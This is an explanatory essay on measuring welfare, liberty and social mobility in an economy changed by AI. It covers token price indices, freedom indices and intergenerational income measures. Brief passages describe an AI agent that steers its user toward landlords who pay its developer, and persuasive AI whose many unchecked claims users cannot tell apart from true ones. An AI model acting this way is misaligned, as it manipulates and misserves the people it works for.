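Statisticians adjust for price changes with a price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods. The index works best when the basket stays much the same from year to year, but AI may change the basket quickly.

A new good has no earlier price to compare with its current one. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, quotes an example from the economists Philip Trammell and Charles Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. He could not have bought antibiotics at any price, so converting his fortune into today's money cannot show how much worse off he was in this respect.

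New goods can even lower GDP growth while making people better off. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, with productivity rising 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, where productivity rises only 1 per cent a year. Food can satisfy people only up to a point, so they gradually shift their spending to music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent. Without string quartets, real GDP would eventually have been far higher, but people would have been worse off.

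Trammell and Jones suggest looking instead at what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, they value a *statistical life* at $10 million. The more people enjoy their lives, for whatever reason, the more they should pay to keep them. The growth rate of lifetime welfare is then the growth rate of this value, plus the rate at which people discount the future, minus the interest rate. The last two terms correct for an extra dollar meaning less to people as they get richer.

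By this method, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime welfare in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional methods. But if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the method implies that welfare has fallen by more than half. The estimate could also be wrong because people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. Labour-replacing AI would make the method harder to apply, because much of the evidence comes from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Researchers would have to rely on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars.

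Free goods cause a simpler error. If a pupil replaces a paid tutor with a free AI tutor, GDP falls by the tutor's fee even if the pupil learns just as much. The ninety people in the example might therefore live better on 50,000 than they used to. GDP can also overstate the standard of living, for example when a bank replaces its telephone staff with a worse chatbot and charges the same fees.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper work

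The price of AI shows how hard it is to adjust for quality. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a much better model appears at the same price. A *matched-model* index compares each product's price only with that same product's earlier price, so it shows no change. A *hedonic* index estimates how price depends on quality, and it shows a fall in price because buyers get more for $10.

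*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied both methods to 21,024 posted prices, using benchmark scores to measure quality. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by 7 per cent a year on the matched-model index and by about 40 per cent a year on the main hedonic index. The larger fall came entirely from better models, since the average posted price rose slightly. The choice of method also matters for official inflation figures, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in its consumer price index.

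The 40 per cent figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Six of the ten benchmarks used to place the models on a common quality scale showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. When Zhu left these six out, the models kept almost exactly the same ranking, but the estimated fall in prices became smaller. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

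Users care more about the price of a finished task than the price per token. A model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens makes the task 50% more expensive. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. Three versions of the calculation disagreed on the direction, and the margin of error for each included no change. The main obstacle was that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months.

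Other researchers report much faster falls because they measure the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this cost falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and Epoch AI found a factor of anywhere from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark and the level. People content with last year's performance get all of this gain, but those who need the best available model, perhaps because their competitors use it, may get little of it. Redwood Research accepts that the cost per task has risen at the frontier, but attributes this to longer tasks and estimates the cost at roughly 3 per cent of what a person would charge for the same work.

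Even a reliable price per task would not show how much people benefit from the tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent, developers recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions).

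Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that elasticity, if AI output and human review start out equal and carry equal weight in one stage of production, an unlimited supply of AI code would raise that stage's output by only 26 per cent.

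Users gained even less than one would expect from the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. MIT Sloan, summarizing the research, reports that neither downloads nor user reviews rose in step with releases. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may need more time to find them; the data do not show which. The data also do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger. Still, an estimate of the public benefit based on the amount of code would have been far too high.

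### Goods whose supply cannot grow

AI cannot increase the supply of some goods, including human attention, land in a particular place, and status. Even if AI could one day review code as well as write it, the people who use the apps would still have only 24 hours in a day. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch called many of these *positional goods*, because getting them depends on how much a person has compared with other people.

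Suppose ten of the hundred houses in the example town have a sea view. If all hundred residents became ten times richer, they would bid up the price of those ten houses, and ninety people would still have no view. If only the town's ten owners became richer, they would probably end up with all ten views, and residents who already had one could lose it.

The supply of housing is only partly fixed. AI could make construction cheaper, and self-driving cars could make long commutes bearable, which would bring more land within reach of the places where people want to live. Towns can also house more people on the same land if their planning rules allow taller buildings. The doubling of rents in the example is therefore a possibility that statisticians should be able to detect, not a prediction.

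The price of human attention could rise or fall. If AI takes over most office work, many more people will have time to teach, nurse or play the violin, and an hour with a person might become cheap. An hour with a particular person, such as a famous musician, would probably become more expensive as the owners of AI grew richer. A price index can track both changes if it treats an hour with a human teacher and an hour with an AI tutor as different products.

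Status is harder to account for because it has no price of its own. People buy it indirectly, through a better address, an expensive degree or the newest AI model to polish a job application. If every applicant buys the newest model, they all spend more and none gains an advantage. National accounts record the extra spending as consumption, so part of a measured rise in living standards may come from purchases that cancel one another out.

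Separate price indices for different kinds of household would be a partial remedy. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics already calculates them for income groups, and for tenants and homeowners. In the example, an index for the ninety would have shown the effect of the higher rents, while an index for the whole town would have given most weight to what the ten owners bought.

### Where to set the floor

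None of the averages can serve as a floor. If the ninety fell from 50,000 to 40,000 while the owners kept their 4.55 million, the geometric mean would still be 28 per cent higher than before AI. Jones and Klenow acknowledge this feature of their approach, which gives every person equal weight, and they reject as extreme the rule of judging a society only by its worst-off member. A floor is less demanding than that rule because it gives special weight to the worst-off only until they have enough.

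An *absolute* floor is a fixed standard that does not rise as a country gets richer. The best-known example is the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $3 a day at 2021 prices, though it is far too low for a rich country. An absolute floor works better as a list of goods than as a sum of money. Suppose the basic necessities in the example town cost 45,000 a year, including 15,000 for housing, and all ninety can afford them. If rents double, the same necessities cost 60,000, and all ninety fall below the floor even though nobody's income has fallen.

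A *relative* floor rises with a country's income, but it matters a great deal whether that income is the median or the mean. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the national median. In the example, that threshold is 30,000 both before and after AI, so nobody counts as at risk. A threshold of 60 per cent of the mean would rise from 30,000 to 300,000, and all ninety would be below it. The median and the mean usually move together when most income comes from wages, so the choice between them has seemed a technical matter. If AI makes them diverge, only the mean will show how much the society could afford to provide.

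Defenders of an absolute floor can argue that a person with a good house, enough food and a doctor does not live in unacceptable conditions just because her neighbours have become millionaires. If the floor keeps rising with output, a society in which everyone lives comfortably might still count as unacceptable. But what a society may reasonably tolerate depends partly on what it would cost to prevent. A government that withheld a $10 cure today would deserve blame, although nobody could blame a government in 1836 for failing to supply antibiotics. In the town, raising the ninety from 50,000 to 60,000 would take 900,000 a year, which is 18 per cent of output before AI but 1.8 per cent afterwards.

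Sen combined the two views by arguing that the floor should be absolute in what people can do, but that the goods they need to do it vary between societies. He borrowed an example from Adam Smith, who observed that a day labourer in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. If schools, banks and public offices came to assume that everyone has an AI assistant, a person without one would be shut out in a similar way, and an assistant would be a necessity.

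This approach sets a minimum that rises with technology but not with every increase in the owners' wealth. The list would include enough food, a secure home of a decent size, treatment for any illness the society can treat cheaply, and the means to take part in public life. Statisticians would reprice it every few years, using what poor households actually pay, and report the share of people who cannot afford it. Their surveys would have to reach people in hostels, prisons and care homes, whom household surveys usually miss and who may be the most likely to fall below the minimum.

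## Measuring individual liberty

A person could afford everything their household needs and still have little liberty. Liberty is also harder to measure than a household budget because researchers disagree about what to count.

### Interference, ability and dependence

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described *negative liberty* as the area in which a person can act without other people interfering. A government that shuts down a newspaper reduces its editor's negative liberty, but a flood that destroys the printing press does not, because nobody interfered.

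*Effective freedom* is the practical ability to do something and is close to what Sen meant by capabilities. No law stops a woman without money from flying to her sister's wedding, but she still can't go. On Berlin's view, she has the liberty to go but lacks the means to use it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that if she boards the plane without a ticket, somebody will remove her, so poverty exposes people to interference.

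*Non-domination* is the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for freedom from arbitrary power, meaning power that its holder can use at will, without answering to the people it affects. A tenant whose landlord can evict her without a reason lacks this freedom even if he never evicts anybody, and she will probably hesitate to complain about damp in her home.

Suppose Ines lives well on a monthly payment from an AI company. The company has never stopped anyone's payment, but it could stop hers tomorrow, and she could not appeal. Ines has negative liberty because nobody interferes with what she does. She also has plenty of effective freedom because the money pays for travel, hobbies and a good doctor. By Pettit's standard she is unfree, and a larger payment would not change that. She would need a legal right to the money or another income to fall back on. The same would be true if a government paid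 her on the same terms.

On a strict reading of negative liberty, Ines would still be free after the company stopped paying her, because refusing to give someone money is not interference unless they have a right to it. Most employees today also depend on an employer who can stop their income, but the employer needs their work and they can often find another job. If AI took away the market value of Ines's work, she would have neither protection.

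Some of Pettit's critics, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. But a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the payment adds up to a 33 per cent chance over 40 years. Pettit replies that the risk may be low only because Ines takes care to please the company, for example by never criticizing it in public. If researchers measured her freedom by how often the company stops payments, the most feared companies could score best.

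### Who scores liberty, and how

Three indices dominate public discussion of liberty. In one of them, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), analysts scored 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100 points. Political rights, such as fair elections, account for 40 points, and civil liberties, such as free expression, for 60. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), the analysts use local contacts, news reports and research on the ground, and regional specialists then check their conclusions.

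Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that freedom scores fell in 54 countries in 2025 and rose in 35, the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains. It also reports that only 21 per cent of people now live in countries with its top rating, Free, down from 46 per cent. India's move from Free to Partly Free in 2020 explains most of that fall, because nearly one person in five lives there.

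The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, collects judgements from more than 4,200 experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and estimates that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies and 7 per cent in liberal democracies.

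*The Human Freedom Index* (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) defines freedom as negative liberty. It is produced for the Cato Institute and the Fraser Institute, two think tanks that favour free markets. The index uses other organisations' published data to score 165 jurisdictions on 87 indicators of personal and economic freedom, ranging from religion and movement to trade and the size of government. The average score fell from 6.97 out of 10 in 2019 to 6.81 in 2023, the latest year available.

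### Where the indices disagree

| Index | Year scored | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 2025 | 81 out of 100, Free | 62 out of 100, Partly Free |
| V-Dem, in Nord and colleagues | 2025 | 51st of 179, no longer a liberal democracy | Autocracy |
| Human Freedom Index, in Vásquez and colleagues | 2023 | 15th of 165 | 110th of 165 |

The indices disagree about the United States partly because the Human Freedom Index does not yet cover 2025. But Freedom House and V-Dem also differ widely on that year. Freedom House lowered the American score from 84 to 81, or by about 4 per cent, while V-Dem lowered it from 0.75 to 0.57, or by 24 per cent.

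The two organisations combine their scores differently. Freedom House adds up its 25 indicators, so a sharp fall in a few of them lowers a country's total by only a few points. V-Dem partly multiplies its two main components, so a low score on one reduces how much the other adds to the total. In 2025 the United States scored 0.74 for electoral democracy and 0.75 for the liberal component, which covers legal equality, civil liberties and checks on the executive. Its overall score was only 0.57.

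Researchers can also disagree about the same data. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote a commentary for the report by Nord and colleagues that defends the data but calls some conclusions about the global decline overstated. They point out that the average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They also call the cut-off points between types of regime arbitrary. V-Dem classifies India, for example, as an "electoral autocracy" and ranks it 105th, as reported in Madhyamam's *India remains electoral autocracy, falls to 105 on Liberal Democracy Index*. If a different cut-off made India a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would fall from 74 per cent to about 56 per cent.

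Hong Kong shows that a place can score well on one kind of liberty and badly on another. The Fraser Institute ranks it first in the world for economic freedom (Mitchell 2025, in *EFW 2025*), but V-Dem places it in the bottom 40 per cent for liberal democracy. Berlin would not have found this contradictory, since he thought an autocrat could leave people a good deal of negative liberty.

None of the three indices would reliably detect Ines's dependence. Freedom House considers threats to freedom from outside the state, but its examples are insurgents and other armed groups. The Human Freedom Index treats large government transfers as a loss of economic freedom, so her country would lose points if the government paid her, even if the law guaranteed the payment for life, but not if a company paid her and could stop at will.

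### Counting the options

Some economists have tried to measure freedom more directly, by comparing the sets of options that people can choose from. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for deciding when one finite set of options offers more freedom than another:

- **No choice is no choice.** Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom: {x} ~ {y}.
- **A second option helps.** Having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
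- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}.

Each of these looks reasonable, but together they imply that only the number of options matters, so A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

By the first axiom, a commuter who can only take a train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car. If both can also take a red car, independence implies that their sets of options, {train, red car} and {blue car, red car}, still offer equal freedom. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, and independence extends this to larger sets, so a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

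Most people would say that a train and a car give the commuter more freedom than two cars that differ only in colour, but counting options rates the two pairs equally. Pattanaik and Xu recognized this problem, which comes from the independence axiom. An AI shopping assistant could make it much worse by generating a thousand versions of the same product, each of which would count as another option.

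Sen objected that the value of the options matters too. He found it odd to say that someone choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone choosing among three she considers good, excellent and superb. He would also reject the first axiom, since being forced to do something terrible is worse for a person's freedom than being forced to do what she would have chosen anyway.

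However, Sen's approach needs a way to value the options. If a set of options is worth only as much as the one the person likes best, removing all the others leaves its value unchanged, and the measure of freedom becomes one of welfare. Her preferences might also have adapted to her circumstances. Berlin warned that if freedom meant getting what one wants, people could become freer by learning to want less. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu considered the preferences that a reasonable person might have. This keeps one person's lowered expectations from distorting the measure, but somebody still has to decide who counts as reasonable.

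Carter and Kramer would measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. Suppose Ines's income comes from a company that would stop paying her if she criticized it. She can criticize the company or keep her income, but not both. Listing the two options separately would hide this. Counting combinations would capture part of her dependence on the company, provided that researchers knew how it would react.

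### Cheap surveillance

Watching people used to take a lot of labour. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of some 16 million, and still could not follow everyone.

AI could make this kind of surveillance much cheaper. Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, and a model costs $1 per million tokens. The model could read a transcript of everything she says for about 2 cents a day, or $8 a year. Doing this for 16 million people would cost about $125 million a year, plus the cost of recording and transcription.

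Existing indices cover part of this problem. Freedom House asks whether people can discuss politics without fear of surveillance or retribution, and V-Dem's experts assess self-censorship in the media. But people don't fear surveillance they don't know about. And if a government recorded everything but arrested nobody for years, measures of interference would barely change while its power over every citizen grew. By Pettit's standard, citizens would lose freedom as soon as officials could search the records at will.

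### AI that persuades

AI can also influence what people choose without removing any of their options. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

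| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good conditions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

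The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

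The final experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and a political campaign would struggle to get most voters to chat for 14 minutes. An assistant that people consult every day would not have this difficulty, and it could repeat its arguments as often as its operator liked.

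Free societies depend on people trying to change each other's minds, so persuasion is not necessarily a threat to liberty. An AI system that gave citizens more accurate information could help them make their own choices. The danger is greater when the company that runs the system can secretly decide which positions the system will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give AI suppliers influence even if everyone had equal access to their models. An index that counts censored newspapers would not measure this influence, because private conversations leave no public record for experts to assess.

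### Autonomy and the first welfare theorem

People may also hand their decisions to AI agents. If Ines asks an agent to find her a flat, she can still legally rent any flat on the market, but she sees only the three the agent selects. Counting her legal options would show no loss of freedom, even if the agent favoured landlords who paid its developer.

In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines what delegation and manipulation mean for the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under certain conditions, including complete markets, the theorem implies that a competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The usual version assumes that people make their own choices, that their preferences are their own and that machines are only tools.

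In Perrier's model, each person's welfare is Wᵢ(xᵢ, rᵢ, s), where xᵢ is the goods she consumes, rᵢ is the rights that protect her autonomy, and s is the institutions of her society. An AI system may be a tool, a delegate acting for somebody, or an entity whose own welfare counts. If a delegate maximizes U while the person it acts for has welfare W, the divergence is D = U − W.

The theorem then needs seven assumptions:

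1. Society settles whose welfare counts before trading begins, including whether any AI system's does.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, or else rules assign or protect it.
3. Each delegate serves the person it acts for, or a priced correction leads it to choices that person would make.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs, preferences or autonomy without compensation or regulation.
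5. Buyers can take account of a product's origin, quality, alignment and legal liability.
6. Nobody has enough market power to set prices, everyone whose welfare counts gets the best they can afford, and technology fixes how the economy uses tools.
7. Welfare varies continuously, and a small change in what a person buys could always make her slightly better off.

Under these assumptions, a competitive equilibrium is efficient even when welfare includes autonomy. The proof follows the classical one. If another outcome made someone better off and nobody worse off, the person who gained would need a bundle of goods and rights that cost more than her current one, or she would already have chosen it. Nobody else's new bundle could cost less than their current one. Together, the new bundles would therefore be worth more at equilibrium prices than anything the economy could produce, so the outcome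 is impossible.

Perrier also derives a limit on how much a person can lose through a delegate. Suppose Ines can afford either of two flats, which would give her welfare of 10 and 7. Her agent's objective assigns them 9 and 11, so the agent picks the worse flat and she loses 3. The divergence, which is the agent's number minus hers, is −1 for the better flat and 4 for the worse one. Her loss cannot exceed the difference between these divergences, 5. The calculation only works if both sets of numbers use the same scale, which would be hard to establish for a real person and a real agent.

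The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Persuasive AI could violate the fourth, and a few dominant AI companies would violate the sixth. If an assumption fails, the economy may still be efficient, but the theorem can no longer show that it is. Perrier therefore presents the theorem partly as a way to help identify whether the problem lies in delegation, manipulation or something else, and suggests remedies such as audits, liability and corrective taxes.

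Efficiency also does not rule out domination. Perrier compares only outcomes under the same institutions, so an economy in which a company may cut Ines off at will could still count as efficient. A law against this would change the institutions, so the theorem does not compare the economy with and without it. The model also allows some rights to have a price, so a poor person might sell part of her autonomy in an efficient market. To protect Ines, a society would need a guaranteed minimum of liberty as well as efficient markets.

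### Indicators of dependence

Existing indices already track censorship, political arrests and unfair trials. Researchers could add a few indicators of dependence and hidden influence:

- the share of people who get more than half their income from one payer that can stop it without an independent decision
- how many months people could afford basic necessities if their largest source of income stopped
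- how often people get an independent hearing before losing a payment or an essential account, and how often they win
- whether critics of a government or company lose payments or services more often than similar people who stay silent
- how many people's messages or movements governments and companies search without a warrant, including automated searches
- whether widely used AI systems argue equally well for opposing political positions when auditors ask them to
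- how often people reverse an AI agent's decision after seeing the options it rejected, and how much it costs them to switch to another agent

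## Measuring social mobility

Researchers usually measure social mobility by comparing adults' incomes with their parents' incomes at a similar age. They can summarize that comparison with several different statistics, and a society can get the best possible score on one and the worst on another.

### Four measures

Absolute mobility is the easiest measure to calculate, because researchers only have to count the people who earn more than their parents did, after adjusting for inflation. The count doesn't reflect how much more each person earns.

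The *intergenerational elasticity* is the number β in this equation:

log(child's income) = α + β log(parent's income)

The term α covers growth that raises everyone's income alike. If one parent earns 1 per cent more than another, their children's incomes will differ by about β per cent on average. If β is 0.5 and a parent earns four times the average, the child can expect to earn 4^0.5, or two, times the average for the next generation, and the grandchild about 1.4 times the average for theirs. If β is 0.2, the child can expect only about 1.3 times the average.

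The grandchild's figure assumes that grandparents matter only through the parents, which may be wrong. The economist Gregory Clark followed rare surnames over several centuries and estimated the persistence of status at about 0.75. At that rate, the grandchild would still be at 2.2 times the average. Many economists dispute his method.

β also mixes two different things. Suppose a government halves the proportional gaps between incomes without changing anyone's place. The child of a parent at four times the average is now at twice the average, and the child of a parent at a quarter of the average is at half. β is 0.5, exactly as in the example above, but nobody has overtaken anybody.

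The *rank-rank slope* avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the gaps. Researchers rank the children from 1 to 100 by income, rank the parents the same way, and calculate how many places higher a child ranks, on average, for each place higher the parents ranked. A slope of 1 means everyone keeps their parents' rank, and a slope of 0 means the parents' rank does not help predict the child's. In American tax records for people born in the early 1980s, the slope is about 0.34, so two children whose parents were 80 places apart end up about 27 places apart on average.

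A *transition table* gives more detail. It divides parents and children into fifths by income and records how many children move from each fifth to every other. If birth made no difference, 20 per cent of the children from the bottom fifth would reach the top fifth. *Where is the Land of Opportunity* (Chetty, Hendren and colleagues, 2014) puts the figure at 4.4 per cent for children from Charlotte, North Carolina, and 12.9 per cent for those from San Jose, California.

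The differences between the measures are easiest to see in extreme cases:

| Hypothetical society | Absolute mobility | β | Rank-rank slope | Bottom fifth to top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every child earns ten times what the parents did and keeps their rank | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone keeps their rank, but proportional gaps halve around the same average | About 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| A lottery decides each child's rank, and incomes at each rank stay the same | About 50% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
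| A lottery decides ranks, and the richest child earns less than the poorest parent did | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The girl from the twentieth family lives in a society like the one in the top row.

### American children who out-earn their parents

Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2017), in *The fading American dream*, estimated absolute mobility for Americans born between 1940 and 1984. They measured the share of children whose family income before tax at about age 30 at least matched their parents' at about the same age. This share fell from 92 per cent of children born in 1940 to 50 per cent of those born in 1984. It fell further for the middle class than for the poor. Between children born in 1940 and those born in 1980, it dropped from 93 to 45 per cent for those with parents in the middle of the income distribution, and from 94 to 70 per cent for those with parents at the 10th percentile.

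No records link most of the older children to their parents, so the researchers combined two kinds of data. They used censuses and surveys to find what each generation earned as a group, and tax records for more than 10 million children born in the early 1980s to measure how children's income ranks relate to their parents' ranks. They assumed that this relationship had been the same since 1940.

The assumption hardly affects the result for children born in 1940. Incomes grew so fast after the war that a child whose parents were at the 80th percentile needed to reach only the 14th percentile of her own generation to match them. Most children would have done at least as well as their parents, however the two generations were paired. When Chetty and colleagues tried every plausible way of pairing parents' and children's ranks, the estimate for 1940 stayed between 84 and 98 per cent. For children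 born in 1984, the range was 14 to 88 per cent, but tax records link those children to their parents directly. Manduca, Hell and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Absolute Income Mobility*, later tested this kind of approximation against linked records from five countries and found that it worked well.

A more serious criticism concerns what to count as income. Chetty and colleagues repeated their calculation with other choices:

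| Choice | Born 1940 | Born 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 92% | 50% |
| Lower inflation, to allow for new and better products | 93% | 59% |
| Adjusted for family size | 93% | 60% |
| Both adjustments, and income after taxes and benefits | 96% | 72% |
| Sons' own earnings compared with their fathers' | 95% | 41% |

Absolute mobility falls in every row, but a country where 72 per cent of people out-earn their parents is very different from one where half do.

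Corinth and Larrimore (2026), in *Has Generational Progress Stalled*, are more optimistic. They compared the median household income of whole American generations at ages 36 to 40, after taxes and benefits. Millennials, born from 1981 onwards, had 20 per cent more than the generation before them. The gain had been 36 per cent for people born just before and during the Second World War, 26 per cent for the baby boomers and 16 per cent for Generation X. Much of the slowdown came about because women's working hours, which rose by more than 40 per cent per generation for the two older groups, hardly rose after that.

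Median income doesn't measure how many people earn more than their own parents, so it can rise even when most children earn less than their parents did. For example, if the parents in three families earn 10, 50 and 100, and their children earn 100, 45 and 60 respectively, the median rises by 20 per cent, from 50 to 60, but two of the three children earn less than their parents did.

The newest figures on young adults' incomes are hard to interpret because so many young adults live with their parents. The Resolution Foundation's *They're coming home* (2026) reports that British people born between 1996 and 2000 had household incomes 18 per cent higher in their early twenties than those born ten years earlier. This figure counts the whole household's income, so young adults living at home are credited with a share of their parents' earnings. Corinth and Larrimore attribute most of the recent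 progress of Americans under 30 to greater reliance on their parents. Local figures for poorer families are worse. Axios's *Columbus millennials are struggling to get ahead* (2024) reports that in 38 of the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, children of low-income families born in 1992 had lower household incomes at 27 than those born in 1978.

To explain the long decline in absolute mobility, Chetty and colleagues calculated what it would have been for children born in 1980 under two scenarios. If the economy had grown as fast as it did for those born in 1940, with the gains shared as unequally as they are now, absolute mobility would have risen from 50 to 62 per cent. If growth had stayed slow but been shared as it was in the earlier period, it would have risen to 80 per cent. They estimate that, with today's distribution, restoring the mobility of the 1940s would take growth of more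 than 6 per cent a year. An AI boom could deliver growth like that, but if it also made incomes more unequal, even that might not be enough.

### Inequality and mobility across countries

Absolute mobility is a poor measure of whether a poor child can overtake a rich one, so researchers use β and the rank-rank slope for that. *Income Inequality, Equality of Opportunity, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Corak, 2013) compares β across rich countries, using the earnings of fathers and of sons born in the early to mid 1960s. β was below 0.2 in Finland, Norway and Denmark, and about 0.5 in Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries with more unequal incomes in the mid-1980s tended to have a higher β, a pattern that the economist Alan Krueger named the *Great Gatsby curve*.

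One explanation for the curve is that inequality changes what parents can do for their children. Rich parents can pay for better schools and neighbourhoods, and they have more reason to do so when good jobs pay far more than bad ones. Public spending can offset this if it goes to nurseries and schools that everybody uses. But Corak does not claim that the curve proves cause and effect. If parents pass on abilities that employers reward, and some populations are more diverse than others, the same curve could appear even if hiring were equally fair in every country. He therefore prefers to compare the United States with Canada, which resembles it more than Denmark does.

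Canada's β is about half the American figure, and the difference comes almost entirely from the top and bottom of the distribution. More than half of American sons with fathers in the top tenth stay in the top three tenths, and about half of those with fathers in the bottom tenth stay in the bottom three tenths. If family background made no difference, each figure would be 30 per cent. Background matters much less for sons from the middle of the distribution in both countries.

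*Intergenerational Income Mobility around the World* (Muñoz Saavedra and Van der Weide, 2025) found the same curve in a larger sample of 87 countries, which contain 84 per cent of the world's people. It also found that richer countries tend to have more mobility. However, nearly all of those countries became rich while most adults worked for pay.

Mayoral, Ray and Genicot find the opposite pattern in *The Great Gatsby Curve*, using a different measure of mobility. They define upward mobility as faster income growth for poorer people than for richer people, and find more of it where inequality was high to begin with. They see no contradiction with the earlier results. In a very unequal country, the poor may gain on the rich a little each year and still have children who end up poor, because the gap was so wide. Their measure is more useful for judging shared prosperity, while β or the rank-rank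 slope is more useful for judging whether birth decides a person's place.

Relative mobility also changes over time, and does not always move with absolute mobility. Jácome, Kuziemko and Naidu (2024) found that relative mobility increased in the United States between people born in the 1910s and those born in the 1940s, and that narrower income gaps between Black and white Americans explain about half of the increase. They also found that studies that left out Black Americans had considerably overstated mobility. Davis and Mazumder (2026), in *The Decline in Intergenerational Mobility after 1980*, found that relative mobility then fell between Americans born around 1950 and those born around 1960, with the rank-rank slope rising from 0.25 to 0.36 and β from 0.28 to 0.45.

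In *Intergenerational Income Persistence in the Millennial Generation*, Gregg, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate a rank-rank slope of 0.287 for sons in England born in 1989 and 1990, almost the same as for those born in 1970. Their β was 0.214, less than half of Corak's British figure. But they measured the sons' earnings at 32, when many future high earners do not yet earn much more than their peers, so the low β doesn't show that Britain has become as mobile as Denmark.

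### Is mobility good in itself?

This research would matter less if mobility were only a sign of something else. The case against valuing mobility for its own sake starts from the fact that ranks are zero-sum. If a girl from the twentieth-ranked family rises to tenth place, ten other families each drop by one. The change is an improvement only if her gain outweighs their losses or the new order is fairer than the old one.

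Every child can earn more than her parents, so absolute mobility is not zero-sum. But it can stay high only if incomes keep rising. In a country where everybody has long had all the goods they want, absolute mobility could fall to zero without making anyone's life worse.

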